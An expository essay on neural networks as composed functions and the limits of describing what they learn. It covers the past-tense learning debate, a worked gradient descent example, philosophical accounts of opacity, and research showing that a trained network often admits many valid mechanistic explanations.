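# Neural networks as composed functions, and the limits on describing what they learn

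## How a neural network is built and trained

A neural network is a mathematical function built by joining many simple functions, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. The simple functions contain adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer sets these numbers by working through examples and making small corrections. People choose the form of the network, the examples and the method of correction, but they don't write the rule that the finished network uses to get from an input to an output. A present-day language model has billions of weights and comes with no statement of that rule.

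Many people conclude that no one can fully describe such a rule from inputs. How true this is depends on the network, what "inputs" means, and what counts as a description. The dispute is much older than language models, and one early version was about English verbs.

### A network for the past tense

Children who correctly say *went* and *came* often later start saying *goed* and *comed*. Linguists read this as evidence that the child has learned a rule (add *-ed*) and applies it too widely. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) set out to show that a mechanism without such a rule could produce the same pattern.

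Their network has 460 input units and 460 output units. Each unit stands for a triple of phonetic features, one from a sound in the word and one from each of its neighbours, and a word switches on the input units for the triples it contains. Every input unit connects to every output unit, giving 460 × 460 = 211,600 weights, and each output unit also has an adjustable threshold. To produce a past tense, each output unit adds up the weights on its connections from the active input units. The further the sum is above the threshold, the more likely the unit is to switch on. All the weights start at zero, and training changes only the weights and thresholds. When an output unit stays off but should have come on, training raises the weight from every active input unit by one and lowers the threshold by one. When an output unit comes on wrongly, training does the opposite.

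Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. Then they added 410 more, mostly regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. (The chapter's summary gives 460 verbs, a figure that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry repeats, but the description of the simulation gives 420.) After the new verbs were added, performance on the common irregular ones fell, and for about twenty rounds the network favoured regularised forms over the correct ones. Then it recovered, much as children do. By the end it made almost no errors on the 420. On 86 verbs that were not used in training, it got over 90 per cent of the output features right. It produced *wept* for *weep* and *clung* for *cling*, but also *catched* and *digged*, and for *mail* it produced both *mailed* and *membled*.

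They concluded that a rule can describe what a system does without being present in the system. They compared this to a honeycomb, where balls of wax press on each other and form a regular pattern that a rule can describe, though the wax doesn't contain the rule. They were less sure how to describe what the network did contain. In one sense, they wrote, it was "one large rule" for getting from stems to past tenses, and in another it was a store of memorised pairs, but they thought neither description was quite right.

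Rumelhart and McClelland also built a toy version with eight input and eight output units, small enough for readers to inspect its weights. Its examples followed a rule they called the rule of 78. Each input consists of one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The output repeats the first two and replaces 7 with 8 or 8 with 7. After training on the 18 possible patterns, each of units 1 to 6 has a weight of about +60 to the output unit with the same number and weights of between −35 and −39 to the other two in its group. For units 7 and 8, the weight to the same number is negative and the weight to the other is positive. A reader can see the rule in these 64 weights, although the network learned it through training and no one programmed it in. Rumelhart and McClelland did not attempt a similar analysis of the full network's 211,600 weights, and judged that network by its outputs.

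Two years later, Pinker and Prince (1988) replied in *On Language and Connectionism*. They raised eight objections, including that the network could not represent certain words, that it could learn rules found in no human language, and that it failed at its own task. Of the 72 unfamiliar regular verbs, they counted 20 with seriously wrong results, a failure rate of 28 per cent. From the same outputs, Rumelhart and McClelland had counted 60 verbs for which the correct form passed their threshold. Both counts are accurate, because for several verbs a correct form and a bizarre one both passed, as with *mailed* and *membled*. Another six verbs, including *jump* and *pump*, produced no clear response. Whether the network succeeded depends on whether it was expected to master the past tense or only to tend towards the correct forms.

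Pinker and Prince's deeper objection was that nothing in the network stands for "any stem". The rule "add *-ed* to the stem" applies to a verb whatever it sounds like. The network had only responses tied to particular sound features, so it could fail to produce an answer for a verb with an unfamiliar combination of features. However, they noted that the absence of visible rules does not settle whether a network follows rules, because one cannot find rules in the circuit diagram of a computer running a theorem-proving program either. They also sketched a learner that uses explicit rules, which gain strength with use and compete with each other, to show that several of the network's successes did not need a network.

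The argument continued for decades. Pinker and others proposed two mechanisms, a rule system and a memory for words. McClelland and Patterson replied in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* that the network account makes opposite predictions, such as that children acquire the regular ending gradually. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) could not say who had won, but they thought the network's core ideas had spread into much of the study of language.

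In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-J, a language model with about six billion parameters and public training text. They generated 200 adjectives that do not occur in that text, such as *tegornable*, *friquish* and *cormasive*, and measured whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the noun in *-ity* or the one in *-ness*. They then fitted two far simpler models to word pairs from the same text. One extracts rules and applies the most reliable rule that matches, while the other stores the known words and predicts the suffix from those most similar to the new adjective.

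The two simple models made the same predictions for adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, where English is regular, so they matched GPT-J equally well. They differed slightly on the variable endings. For *-ous*, the best analogy model agreed with GPT-J on 70.3 per cent of choices and the best rule model on 65.7 per cent. For *-ive*, the figures were 68.8 and 66.2 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Real words provided better evidence. GPT-J was more confident about nouns that had appeared often in its training text than about rare ones, even in the most regular classes, and a rule that ignores individual words would not produce this difference.

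Hofmann and colleagues concluded that their findings refute the idea that GPT-J forms these nouns by rule. The frequency effect does count against a rule in the linguist's sense, where only a symbolic description of the input matters. But agreement of 70 per cent leaves much unexplained, since a coin toss would agree with GPT-J half the time. The method also compares only outputs, so it does not locate an analogy-making process in the weights. Moreover, an analogy over stored examples is a procedure that one could write down. In what follows, "learned rule" therefore has a wider sense than the linguist's. It means a description of how a trained network gets from input to output that is shorter than the list of weights and holds on inputs not yet tried. Looking up similar words would qualify if the list of words were short enough.

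### Layers and how they compose

Most networks consist of layers, and a layer is a function of its parameters and its input. *Backprop as Functor* (Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras, 2017) represents a layer as a function I: P × A → B, where P is the parameter space, the set of all possible settings of the layer's parameters, A is the set of possible inputs, and B is the set of possible outputs.

One of their examples has two inputs, two outputs and three connections:

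I = ( σ(w₁₁·a₁ + w₁), σ(w₂₁·a₁ + w₂₂·a₂ + w₂) )

The numbers a₁ and a₂ are the inputs. There are three weights (w₁₁, w₂₁, w₂₂) and two constants called biases (w₁, w₂), so a point in P is a list of five numbers. The symbol σ stands for a fixed function called the activation function. A common choice today is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The past-tense network is a single layer of this general kind, except that its output is partly random. It has 211,600 weights and 460 biases, so its parameter space has 212,060 dimensions.

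Now let a second layer J: Q × B → C take the first layer's output as its input. The result is again a function of parameters and input:

(p, q, a) ↦ J(q, I(p, a))

Its parameter space is P × Q, since to specify the combined function one has to give a setting p for the first layer together with a setting q for the second. If P has five dimensions and Q has seven, P × Q has twelve. Feeding one function's output into the next in this way is function composition, and a network with k layers just repeats it:

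f(p₁, …, pₖ, x) = Iₖ(pₖ, … I₂(p₂, I₁(p₁, x)) … )

The architecture is the fixed part of this formula: which functions it uses, their order, and their sizes. It defines a family of functions, one for each point in parameter space, and training selects one of these points.

Without the nonlinear function σ in each layer, adding layers would achieve nothing, because b·(a·x) equals (b·a)·x and two linear layers are therefore equivalent to one. A weight in the second layer multiplies the first layer's output, so no one can describe what that weight does without first describing what the first layer does. This becomes harder with each added layer.

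### One step of training

Training needs a measure of error, such as the squared error, (output − target)². The gradient of the error lists how fast the error rises as each parameter increases. To reduce the error, gradient descent multiplies each parameter's entry in the gradient by a small, fixed step size and subtracts the result from that parameter. It then repeats the process with the next example.

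The smallest network on which this is interesting has two layers and one weight in each:

output = b · max(0, a·x)

Training starts with a = 1 and b = 0.5 and uses a single example, with input x = 1 and target 1. The step size is 0.1. The first layer outputs 1, the network outputs 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25.

The effect of each weight on the error can be calculated with the chain rule from calculus. Under this rule, the rate of change through a composition of functions is the product of the rates at each stage. The error changes with the output at a rate of 2·(0.5 − 1) = −1. The output changes with b at a rate equal to the first layer's output, which is 1, so the error changes with b at a rate of −1 × 1 = −1. The output changes with a at a rate of b·x = 0.5, so the error changes with a at a rate of −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Both rates are negative, so both weights should go up. The weight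 b rises by 0.1 × 1 to 0.6, and a rises by 0.1 × 0.5 to 1.05.

The new output is 0.6 × 1.05 = 0.63, and the squared error drops from 0.25 to about 0.14. A second step brings the output to about 0.74. With more steps, the output approaches 1 and the weights settle near a = 1.20 and b = 0.84. Large networks train in the same way, but with more weights and more examples. They use a procedure called backpropagation, which computes the rates from the last layer to the first to avoid repeating calculations.

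Fong and colleagues showed that the training rules compose just as the functions do. They used category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies things one can join end to end. A training example supplies a target for the last layer but none for the layer before it, so they add to each layer a request function, which computes what input would have served better. The earlier layer takes that value as its target. In the example above, the second layer received 1 and its request function returns 1.25. Training the first layer alone on input 1 and target 1.25 moves a to 1.05, as before. Their theorem states that, for a fixed step size, smooth functions and a suitable error measure such as squared error, composing the layers and then applying gradient descent gives the same result as applying it to each layer and then composing. The function max(0, z) has a kink at zero, but the example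 stays clear of it. Mathematicians are still developing the construction, for example in *Learners are Almost Free Compact Closed* (2025). It is a full and rather elegant description of how a network learns, but it doesn't describe what any particular network has learned, because it holds whatever the training data.

Other weights give the same function as 1.20 and 0.84. Whenever a is positive, b·max(0, a·x) equals a·b·max(0, x), so only the product of the weights affects the output. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01) all give max(0, x). Training that starts at a = 0.5 and b = 1 instead ends near a = 0.84 and b = 1.20, which are different weights for the same function. In a larger network, each middle-layer unit of this type can be rescaled independently, and the units can be reordered, along with their weights, without changing any output. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders.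 Comparing two networks weight by weight is therefore a poor way to find out whether they compute the same function.

The choice of point can affect how a network responds to further training. The networks (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give identical outputs on every input. After one more training step on a new example, input 1 with target 2, the first moves to (1.2, 1.2) and its output becomes 1.44, while the second moves to (2.1, 0.9) and its output becomes 1.89. So even a complete record of a network's outputs can leave out how it will respond to fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data.

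### What examples leave open

When a and b are positive, the small network's architecture allows it to compute only multiples of max(0, x), so a single example is enough to determine the function. Networks of useful size can compute a much wider range of functions.

Suppose that f gives the right answer on the examples x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Define

g(x) = f(x) + c·(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

At each example, one of the brackets is zero, so the added term is zero and g gives the same answer as f. Everywhere else they differ, and c can be chosen to make the difference as large as we like. For the examples 1 → 1, 2 → 2 and 3 → 3, the obvious function is f(x) = x, which gives 4 at x = 4. Adding (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) changes that answer to 10, and adding 1,000 times that term changes it to 6,004. A fourth example, 4 → 4, would rule out both of these alternatives, but infinitely many other functions would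 still fit all four examples.

A network cannot be just any function, but a theorem from 1989 shows that networks with enough units can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded range, so a large architecture contains close relatives of both f and g. In practice, the choice between them depends on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to settle on some of the functions that fit the examples and not on others. This bias comes from the method, not the examples, and the networks that predict planetary orbits will illustrate it.

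A better objection is that the argument depends on there being an input nobody has tried. If there are only finitely many possible inputs and someone tries them all, only one function fits the results. The toy network for the rule of 78 has 18 legitimate inputs, which a person could check by hand in an afternoon. But the full past-tense network has 460 input units, each on or off, so it has 2⁴⁶⁰ possible input patterns, a number with 139 digits. Although few of these patterns correspond to English verbs, trying every input becomes impractical well before the inputs are as large as photographs or paragraphs of text.

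Pinker and Prince had noticed the same difficulty with verbs. Someone who hears *sleep* and *slept* might conclude that the English past tense changes the vowel and adds a *t*, but that pattern might hold for all stems, only for stems with that vowel, or only for *sleep*. They stressed that the problem comes from the task, so every learner faces it, whether a network, a system with explicit rules, or a child.

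### Data, behaviour and weights

The claim that nobody can fully describe a learned rule from inputs combines several questions. One is whether the training data determine the function that the trained network computes. Another is whether a network's behaviour, meaning the outputs it gives to inputs, determines its mechanism, meaning the steps inside it that produce those outputs. A third is whether people can turn the weights into a usable description.

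"Inputs" can mean the training data. The claim is then about what one could work out from the examples, and the argument with the vanishing term shows that the examples alone do not determine the function the network learns. Someone who also has the architecture, starting weights, step size and order of the examples can rerun the training and get the same weights, apart from hardware rounding errors. But the result is another copy of the network, which is as hard to read as the first.

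"Inputs" can also mean the examples used to test a finished network. The argument about the vanishing term applies here too, because a finite set of tests doesn't determine what the network does on other inputs. Even complete knowledge of its behaviour would not determine the mechanism that produces it. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are a trivial example, and the network that computes exclusive-or will be a more informative one, where different intermediate steps give the same outputs. The same problem ran throughout the verb debate. A rule and an analogy give the same answers on regular words, so Hofmann and colleagues had to look for irregular ones.

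Neither sense of the word covers the weights. Someone who has the weights can feed in examples and watch the results, but can also read the numbers, trace an intermediate value, or change one and see what happens. Whether this produces a usable description has to be checked for each network. It clearly does for the toy network with 64 weights. The two negative arguments above are sound, but they do not show that it fails for any other network.

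### Whether anything is hidden

One response is that nothing about a neural network is hidden. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that neural networks are fully transparent in a straightforward mathematical sense, though his argument does not end there. Every weight can be inspected, even when there are billions, and a computer can carry out the calculation.

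This view has more merit than people usually allow. The weights and architecture together determine exactly what the network will do on every input, including those nobody has tried. A shorter rule that agrees with the weights everywhere adds only convenience, and one that disagrees somewhere is wrong there. There may also be no simpler rule to find. The later example of a language model that adds two numbers will introduce the argument that some networks have no short description. On this view, Rumelhart and McClelland's "one large rule" was the correct answer, and they need not have hesitated over it.

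People can use the weights to work out the network's output for only one input at a time. Anyone can recompute the sums that lead from *mail* to *membled* and still have no idea which other verbs the network will treat the same way. People who want to rely on a system generally need to know how it handles whole classes of input, and for that purpose a list of 212,060 numbers is little better than the network itself. According to Duede, the formula of a trained network generally has no intelligible interpretation in terms of what the network is about. This is called opacity, which means that people cannot grasp how a system works even when they have every number in it. The view that nothing is hidden is therefore right that the numbers aren't secret, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people can't understand the network.

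Philosophers define opacity in several ways. In Paul Humphreys's definition, the broadest, a process is epistemically opaque to a scientist who cannot know all the factors that matter for accepting claims based on it. The same program can therefore be opaque to one reader and clear to another. Kathleen Creel separates three levels at which a computer system may be transparent: the algorithm, or the high-level rules that lead from input to output; the structure, or how the code realises the algorithm; and the run, or what happens in an actual execution. The code that runs a neural network is short and easy to follow, since it multiplies, adds and applies σ. But reading it does little to make the network transparent in Creel's sense, because the algorithm of interest lies in the weights. No one has identified that algorithm, so no one can see how the weights realise it.

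Duede, summarising Creel, says that a network's algorithm is hard to recover because it develops autonomously in training. But that alone does not make an algorithm hard to recover. The algorithm for the rule of 78 also developed in training, and a reader can find it in the weights in a few minutes. The size of a network and the interaction of its layers seem to be better explanations for the difficulty.

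Other distinctions separate how a network is trained from the trained network itself. Florian Boge distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns the way a network changes its function in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what it has learned. Anders Søgaard similarly calls a network training-opaque when experts inspecting it cannot say how its training data produced its parameters, and inference-opaque when they cannot say why, in general, it gives the output it does for an input. Most recently, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, which is not knowing which real-world patterns the trained function encodes, from learning opacity, which is not understanding how the weights change during training.

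The rule for each training step fits on one line, and Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, treat the procedure as transparent because students in a first course write their own implementations of it, including the chain rule. This conflicts less than it appears to with Stein and Raidl, who call training opaque because of the course the weights take when the procedure runs for a very long time. They attribute the opacity to three features of training: sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback, and sensitivity to the data. The first two already occur in the network with two weights, where the starting point decided where the weights settled and the corrections to a and b each depended on the current value of the other weight. With only two weights, one can follow this on paper. Stein and Raidl suspect that with many weights the opacity may be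 impossible to remove, because a method without these features would no longer be the same method of learning.

These terms do not match exactly, but how-opacity, training-opacity and learning opacity all concern how training produces the function from the data, while what-opacity, inference-opacity and Creel's algorithmic level concern what one can learn from the finished weights. A person can understand one much better than the other. With the rule of 78, for instance, reading the finished weights is easier than following the hundreds of corrections that produced them.

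How much this matters for trust depends on how people use the output. Duede and Davey compare neural networks with the program that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in the 1970s to prove the four colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. The program had to check 1,834 cases, and no human could survey all of its work, but Appel and Haken could say at every moment which case it was checking and how. Nobody could say as much about a network trained to sort graphs by whether they are four-colourable, even if it had a perfect test record, and Duede and Davey would not count its verdicts as mathematical knowledge. They would count a proof produced by a network if a checker whose steps people understand confirmed it, regardless of how the network found the proof. Duede makes a similar case for science at large. In one of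 his examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots from others, found out which of the others it relied on, and used that as a hint towards a conjecture. They then had to justify the conjecture by other means, so the network's opacity didn't matter. A medical diagnosis or a steering command usually comes with no such independent check. People act on the output itself, and if they want grounds for it beyond a good record on past cases, they have to look for them in the network.

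## A network that computes exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1, that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. A single layer like the past-tense network cannot compute it. Suppose a unit comes on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above some threshold. It has to stay off at (0, 0), so the threshold cannot be negative. It has to come on at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each weight must be above the threshold. Since the threshold is not negative, the sum of the weights is also above it, and the unit wrongly comes on at (1, 1).

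Adding a layer lets a network compute exclusive-or, and it can do so in more than one way. A person can check every input and every unit by hand, so exclusive-or is a convenient case for asking whether a network's behaviour determines its mechanism.

### Two networks made by hand

Write r(z) for max(0, z). Here are two networks, each with two hidden units (units between the input and the output):

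A = r(x₁ + x₂) − 2·r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = r(x₁ − x₂) + r(x₂ − x₁)

| Input | r(x₁ + x₂) | r(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output of A | r(x₁ − x₂) | r(x₂ − x₁) | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B give the same outputs on the four binary inputs, so their behaviour is identical if they never receive any others. But A counts the ones and cancels the count when it reaches two, while B measures how far apart the inputs are. At (0.5, 0.5), A gives 1 and B gives 0.

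Testing more inputs does not always reveal the difference between the two networks. When x₂ is 0, both give x₁ for any x₁ between 0 and 1, and when x₂ is 1, both give 1 − x₁. By symmetry, they agree on all four edges of the square whose corners are the binary inputs, so even thousands of tests on the edges would not distinguish them. They disagree at every point inside the square.

Many changes to a network's weights leave all its outputs the same. One can reorder the m hidden units of a layer in m! ways, or rescale their weights so that the changes cancel. Neither operation could turn A into B, because A and B give different outputs at (0.5, 0.5).

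Someone who can change values inside the networks can tell A and B apart using only binary inputs. Such a change, made while the network runs to test what a value causes, is called an intervention. Forcing r(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to 0 in A changes the output only at (1, 1), from 0 to 2. Forcing r(x₂ − x₁) to 0 in B changes the output only at (0, 1), from 1 to 0.

It is harder to say which part of a network computes exclusive-or when the network has more units than it needs. If we put A and B side by side and add their outputs, the combined network has four hidden units and gives 0, 2, 2 and 0 on the binary inputs. This is exclusive-or if we count anything above 0.5 as 1. The network still computes exclusive-or if we delete either A's units or B's, so we have no more reason to pick one half than the other as the part that computes it.

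### Counting the explanations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover a network's mechanism from its weights and internal activity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for a computer to work through the candidate explanations.

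Méloux and colleagues divide the field's methods into two strategies. In the one they call "where-then-what", a researcher first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that carries out the behaviour, and then works out what its units do. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit and ran each one without the rest of the network. They called a circuit perfect if it made no errors on the exclusive-or test data.

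To interpret a perfect circuit, they looked for a cut-off for each unit that divides its activity into "0" and "1", and for a logic gate that produces those values from the values of the units feeding into it. In network A, for example, the unit r(x₁ + x₂) takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It computes OR (at least one input is on) if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and AND (both are on) if it is between 1 and 2. The other unit, r(x₁ + x₂ − 1), can only be AND. Labelling the units OR and AND works, since the output is then "OR but not AND", but labelling both AND fails because (0, 0) and (0, 1) then give the units the same binary values but need different outputs.

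In the trained network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits. Each had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, which makes 45,543 in all.

The other strategy, "what-then-where", starts from a formula and searches the network for units that carry its intermediate values. The test uses interventions. Take one input as the base and another as the source. Run the network on the source and record the activity of the units that supposedly carry, say, AND. Then run it on the base while forcing those units to the recorded activity, make the same swap in the formula, and compare the outputs. The score is called intervention interchange accuracy:

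IIA = (pairs of base and source on which network and formula agree) ÷ (all pairs)

Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, which give 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. A match is perfect when the score is 1 for every intermediate value in the formula.

"OR but not AND" passes this test on network A. For example, with base (1, 0) and source (1, 1), the swap sets AND to 1, so the formula gives 0. The network gives 1 − 2 = −1, which also counts as 0. The formula behind B, "x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁", fails on A because A's hidden units have the same values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they don't show which input was on. Similarly, the formula behind A fails on B because B's hidden units are all zero at both (0, 0) and (1, 1). With only two hidden units, the causal test separates the two mechanisms.

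Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate formulas on the trained network, which has six hidden units, and found perfect matches for both. They found 159 matches in total, counting only those they call minimal, which excludes matches nested inside a larger one.

These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. For a second network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list some of the explanations in full, including all 24 interpretations of one circuit. Some of these interpretations differ only in whether a unit computes OR or copies one of its inputs, and the two gates differ only on an input combination that never occurs in that circuit. Another unit can be read as "not both" or "neither" depending on the cut-off, which probably means that it has three levels of activity and that no two-valued label fits it well. Of the 56 formulas they tried on this network, four matched.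 Two of the four refer to the same units and describe the same computation, one as "either, and not both" and the other as "not (both or neither)".

Other differences are real. In that second network, either of two units can serve as the OR unit, and each of 59 different circuits computes exclusive-or on its own. This is the same situation as with A and B side by side, except that it arose from training rather than design.

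### Size, tasks and handwritten digits

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks trained to compute logic gates. As the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one minimal match. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network.

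They also trained networks with three units per hidden layer on one to six gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as they added gates, up to four, and then showed no clear change. The fall fits their expectation that a network with more tasks would use its units more efficiently.

More careful training still left many possible explanations. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of matching formulas. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

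An exhaustive search isn't feasible for a large network, so Méloux and colleagues tried a partial one. They trained a network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. It had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units each, and then three layers of three units each before the output. They cut it at the first of the three-unit layers and searched only the part after the cut, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier part can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. The argument is sound, but the part they searched is about as small as the exclusive-or networks, so the result is weak evidence of how many explanations the layers of 128 units allow.

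### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that several explanations may each be useful. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and nobody thinks this makes mechanics unreliable. Interpretability researchers have made a similar argument. Critics of one popular method warned that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders answered that the explanations still let people predict and control the model's behavior.

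This is a good answer for some purposes. Anyone who only wants to know what the combined network does with binary inputs can use either half as a description. But the two descriptions give different predictions for (0.5, 0.5), and for what will happen if someone removes a unit. The two formulations of mechanics never come apart in this way. An explanation that has worked for one purpose therefore needs checking again before anyone uses it for another. (Some guarantees need no explanation at all: one can prove bounds on a network's output without knowing its mechanism.)

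Others would make the tests stricter. In the combined network, each half passes as a full explanation if the test is zero circuit error, but both fail the causal test. For example, when A's formula is tested with base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), the swap sets OR to 0, so the formula gives 0. But B's half still contributes 1, and the network's output counts as 1. The network runs two mechanisms in parallel, and the causal test shows that neither half is a full explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest going further and requiring an explanation to account for every component, with a causal reason for each one it leaves out. They doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would be enough, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments either.

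The strictness of the causal test also depends on how researchers are allowed to read the units. Méloux and colleagues divided the activity of particular units into ranges. A more flexible method might first transform the whole layer and look for OR or AND in the result. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any reversible transformation is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions every network matches every algorithm for its task. They also tested language models with random weights, which could not complete "John gave the drink to" with the name of the other person in the sentence. With flexible enough transformations, these models still matched an algorithm for the task perfectly.

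Allowing only linear transformations avoids this result. But there is good evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, and a linear test would miss it. So the test needs an assumption about how networks store information, and passing the test can't show that the assumption is true. The position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state such assumptions. Two of its examples are that a circuit includes every causal pathway and that an intervention doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Anyone who reported A's half of the combined network as the whole mechanism would be making the first assumption, and it would be false.

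Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address the easier question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They programmed six methods of checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. Their measure, which compares the variants' internal activity, distinguished the six methods and gave the sorting methods a higher average similarity to each other (0.43) than to the counting methods (0.01). A measure like this could help where networks learn different algorithms for one task, as they do with modular addition. To apply it to a real language model, though, Sun and Toneva make variants by altering the components outside a circuit that other researchers have found. If several circuits are equally valid, the choice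 of circuit could affect the answer.

### Circuits in language models

The searched parts of the networks in these counts have at most a few dozen units, while language models have millions. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but they think anyone who claims this should show why. Several studies in 2026 investigated whether it does.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the model should produce D. Circuits extracted with common words differed from those extracted with rare words, but circuits also differed when an extraction was repeated with words of the same frequency. Circuits found with rare words worked about as well on common ones, and in all but the smallest model,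 a core that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99 per cent of their performance. Swapping internal activity between rare and common words made no difference. To check that their tests could find a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two separate rules, and the tests detected the difference.

They concluded that the search had sampled from many equivalent circuits for one mechanism. On this evidence, a circuit's exact list of connections depends partly on how the search happened to run, and the shared core is a better guide to the mechanism. The task is very simple, however, so this may not hold elsewhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also starts from the result of Méloux and colleagues, but reports that its alternative circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

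In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied groups of 12 neurons, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each. The models were given questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity when the model was asked only about the first step. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, the intermediate answer, such as Simba, then scored higher than the final answer. Replacing the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

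The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it was confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test.

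In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activity with their activity from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly constant from one question to the next. The model depended on these neurons, but they seem to have carried no information about any particular city, even though researchers would normally take the effect of zeroing them as a sign that they matter to the question.

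### Two networks that draw the same skull

The differences described so far between networks with the same behaviour matter mostly to someone trying to explain them. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that such differences also affect what a network can become.

The example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network draws each picture. The network's inputs are a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and its output is the pixel's colour. The site showed a visitor 15 pictures, the visitor picked favourites, and the software mutated and combined their networks to make the next 15. There was no target picture. Over many generations, visitors bred pictures of butterflies, apples and a skull.

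Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to reproduce the skull. The two skulls look identical. Training used all 65,536 pixels, so the comparison covers nearly all of both networks' behaviour, which isn't feasible for a language model.

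Each hidden unit has a value at every pixel, so one can draw it as a picture too. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and remains, and some units correspond to features such as the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output is symmetric, and many units show fine, irregular patterns that look nothing like a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, because the network represents a single idea, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected pieces and mixes them with pieces of unrelated ideas.

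They tested this by gradually changing one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the bred skull, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink. In the bred apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the trained networks mostly distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry.

Networks A and B show the same contrast on a small scale. Exclusive-or is symmetric, meaning that swapping the inputs doesn't change the output. A stays symmetric if either of its output weights changes, because both of its hidden units depend only on the sum of the inputs. B handles (1, 0) and (0, 1) with separate units, so its output is symmetric only as long as their weights happen to match. If one of B's output weights goes from 1 to 1.5, the output at (1, 0) becomes 1.5 while the output at (0, 1) stays at 1.

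Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to show, trying to present both kinds of network at their best, and published the full set of changes. They also considered that the trained network might be well organised in terms of combinations of units, which changing single weights could miss. Changing weights in random directions gave the same contrast. A standard method for finding the main patterns in each layer made the trained network look only slightly more orderly. Networks that used only max(0, z) instead of Picbreeder's unusual mix of activation functions were also disorganised.

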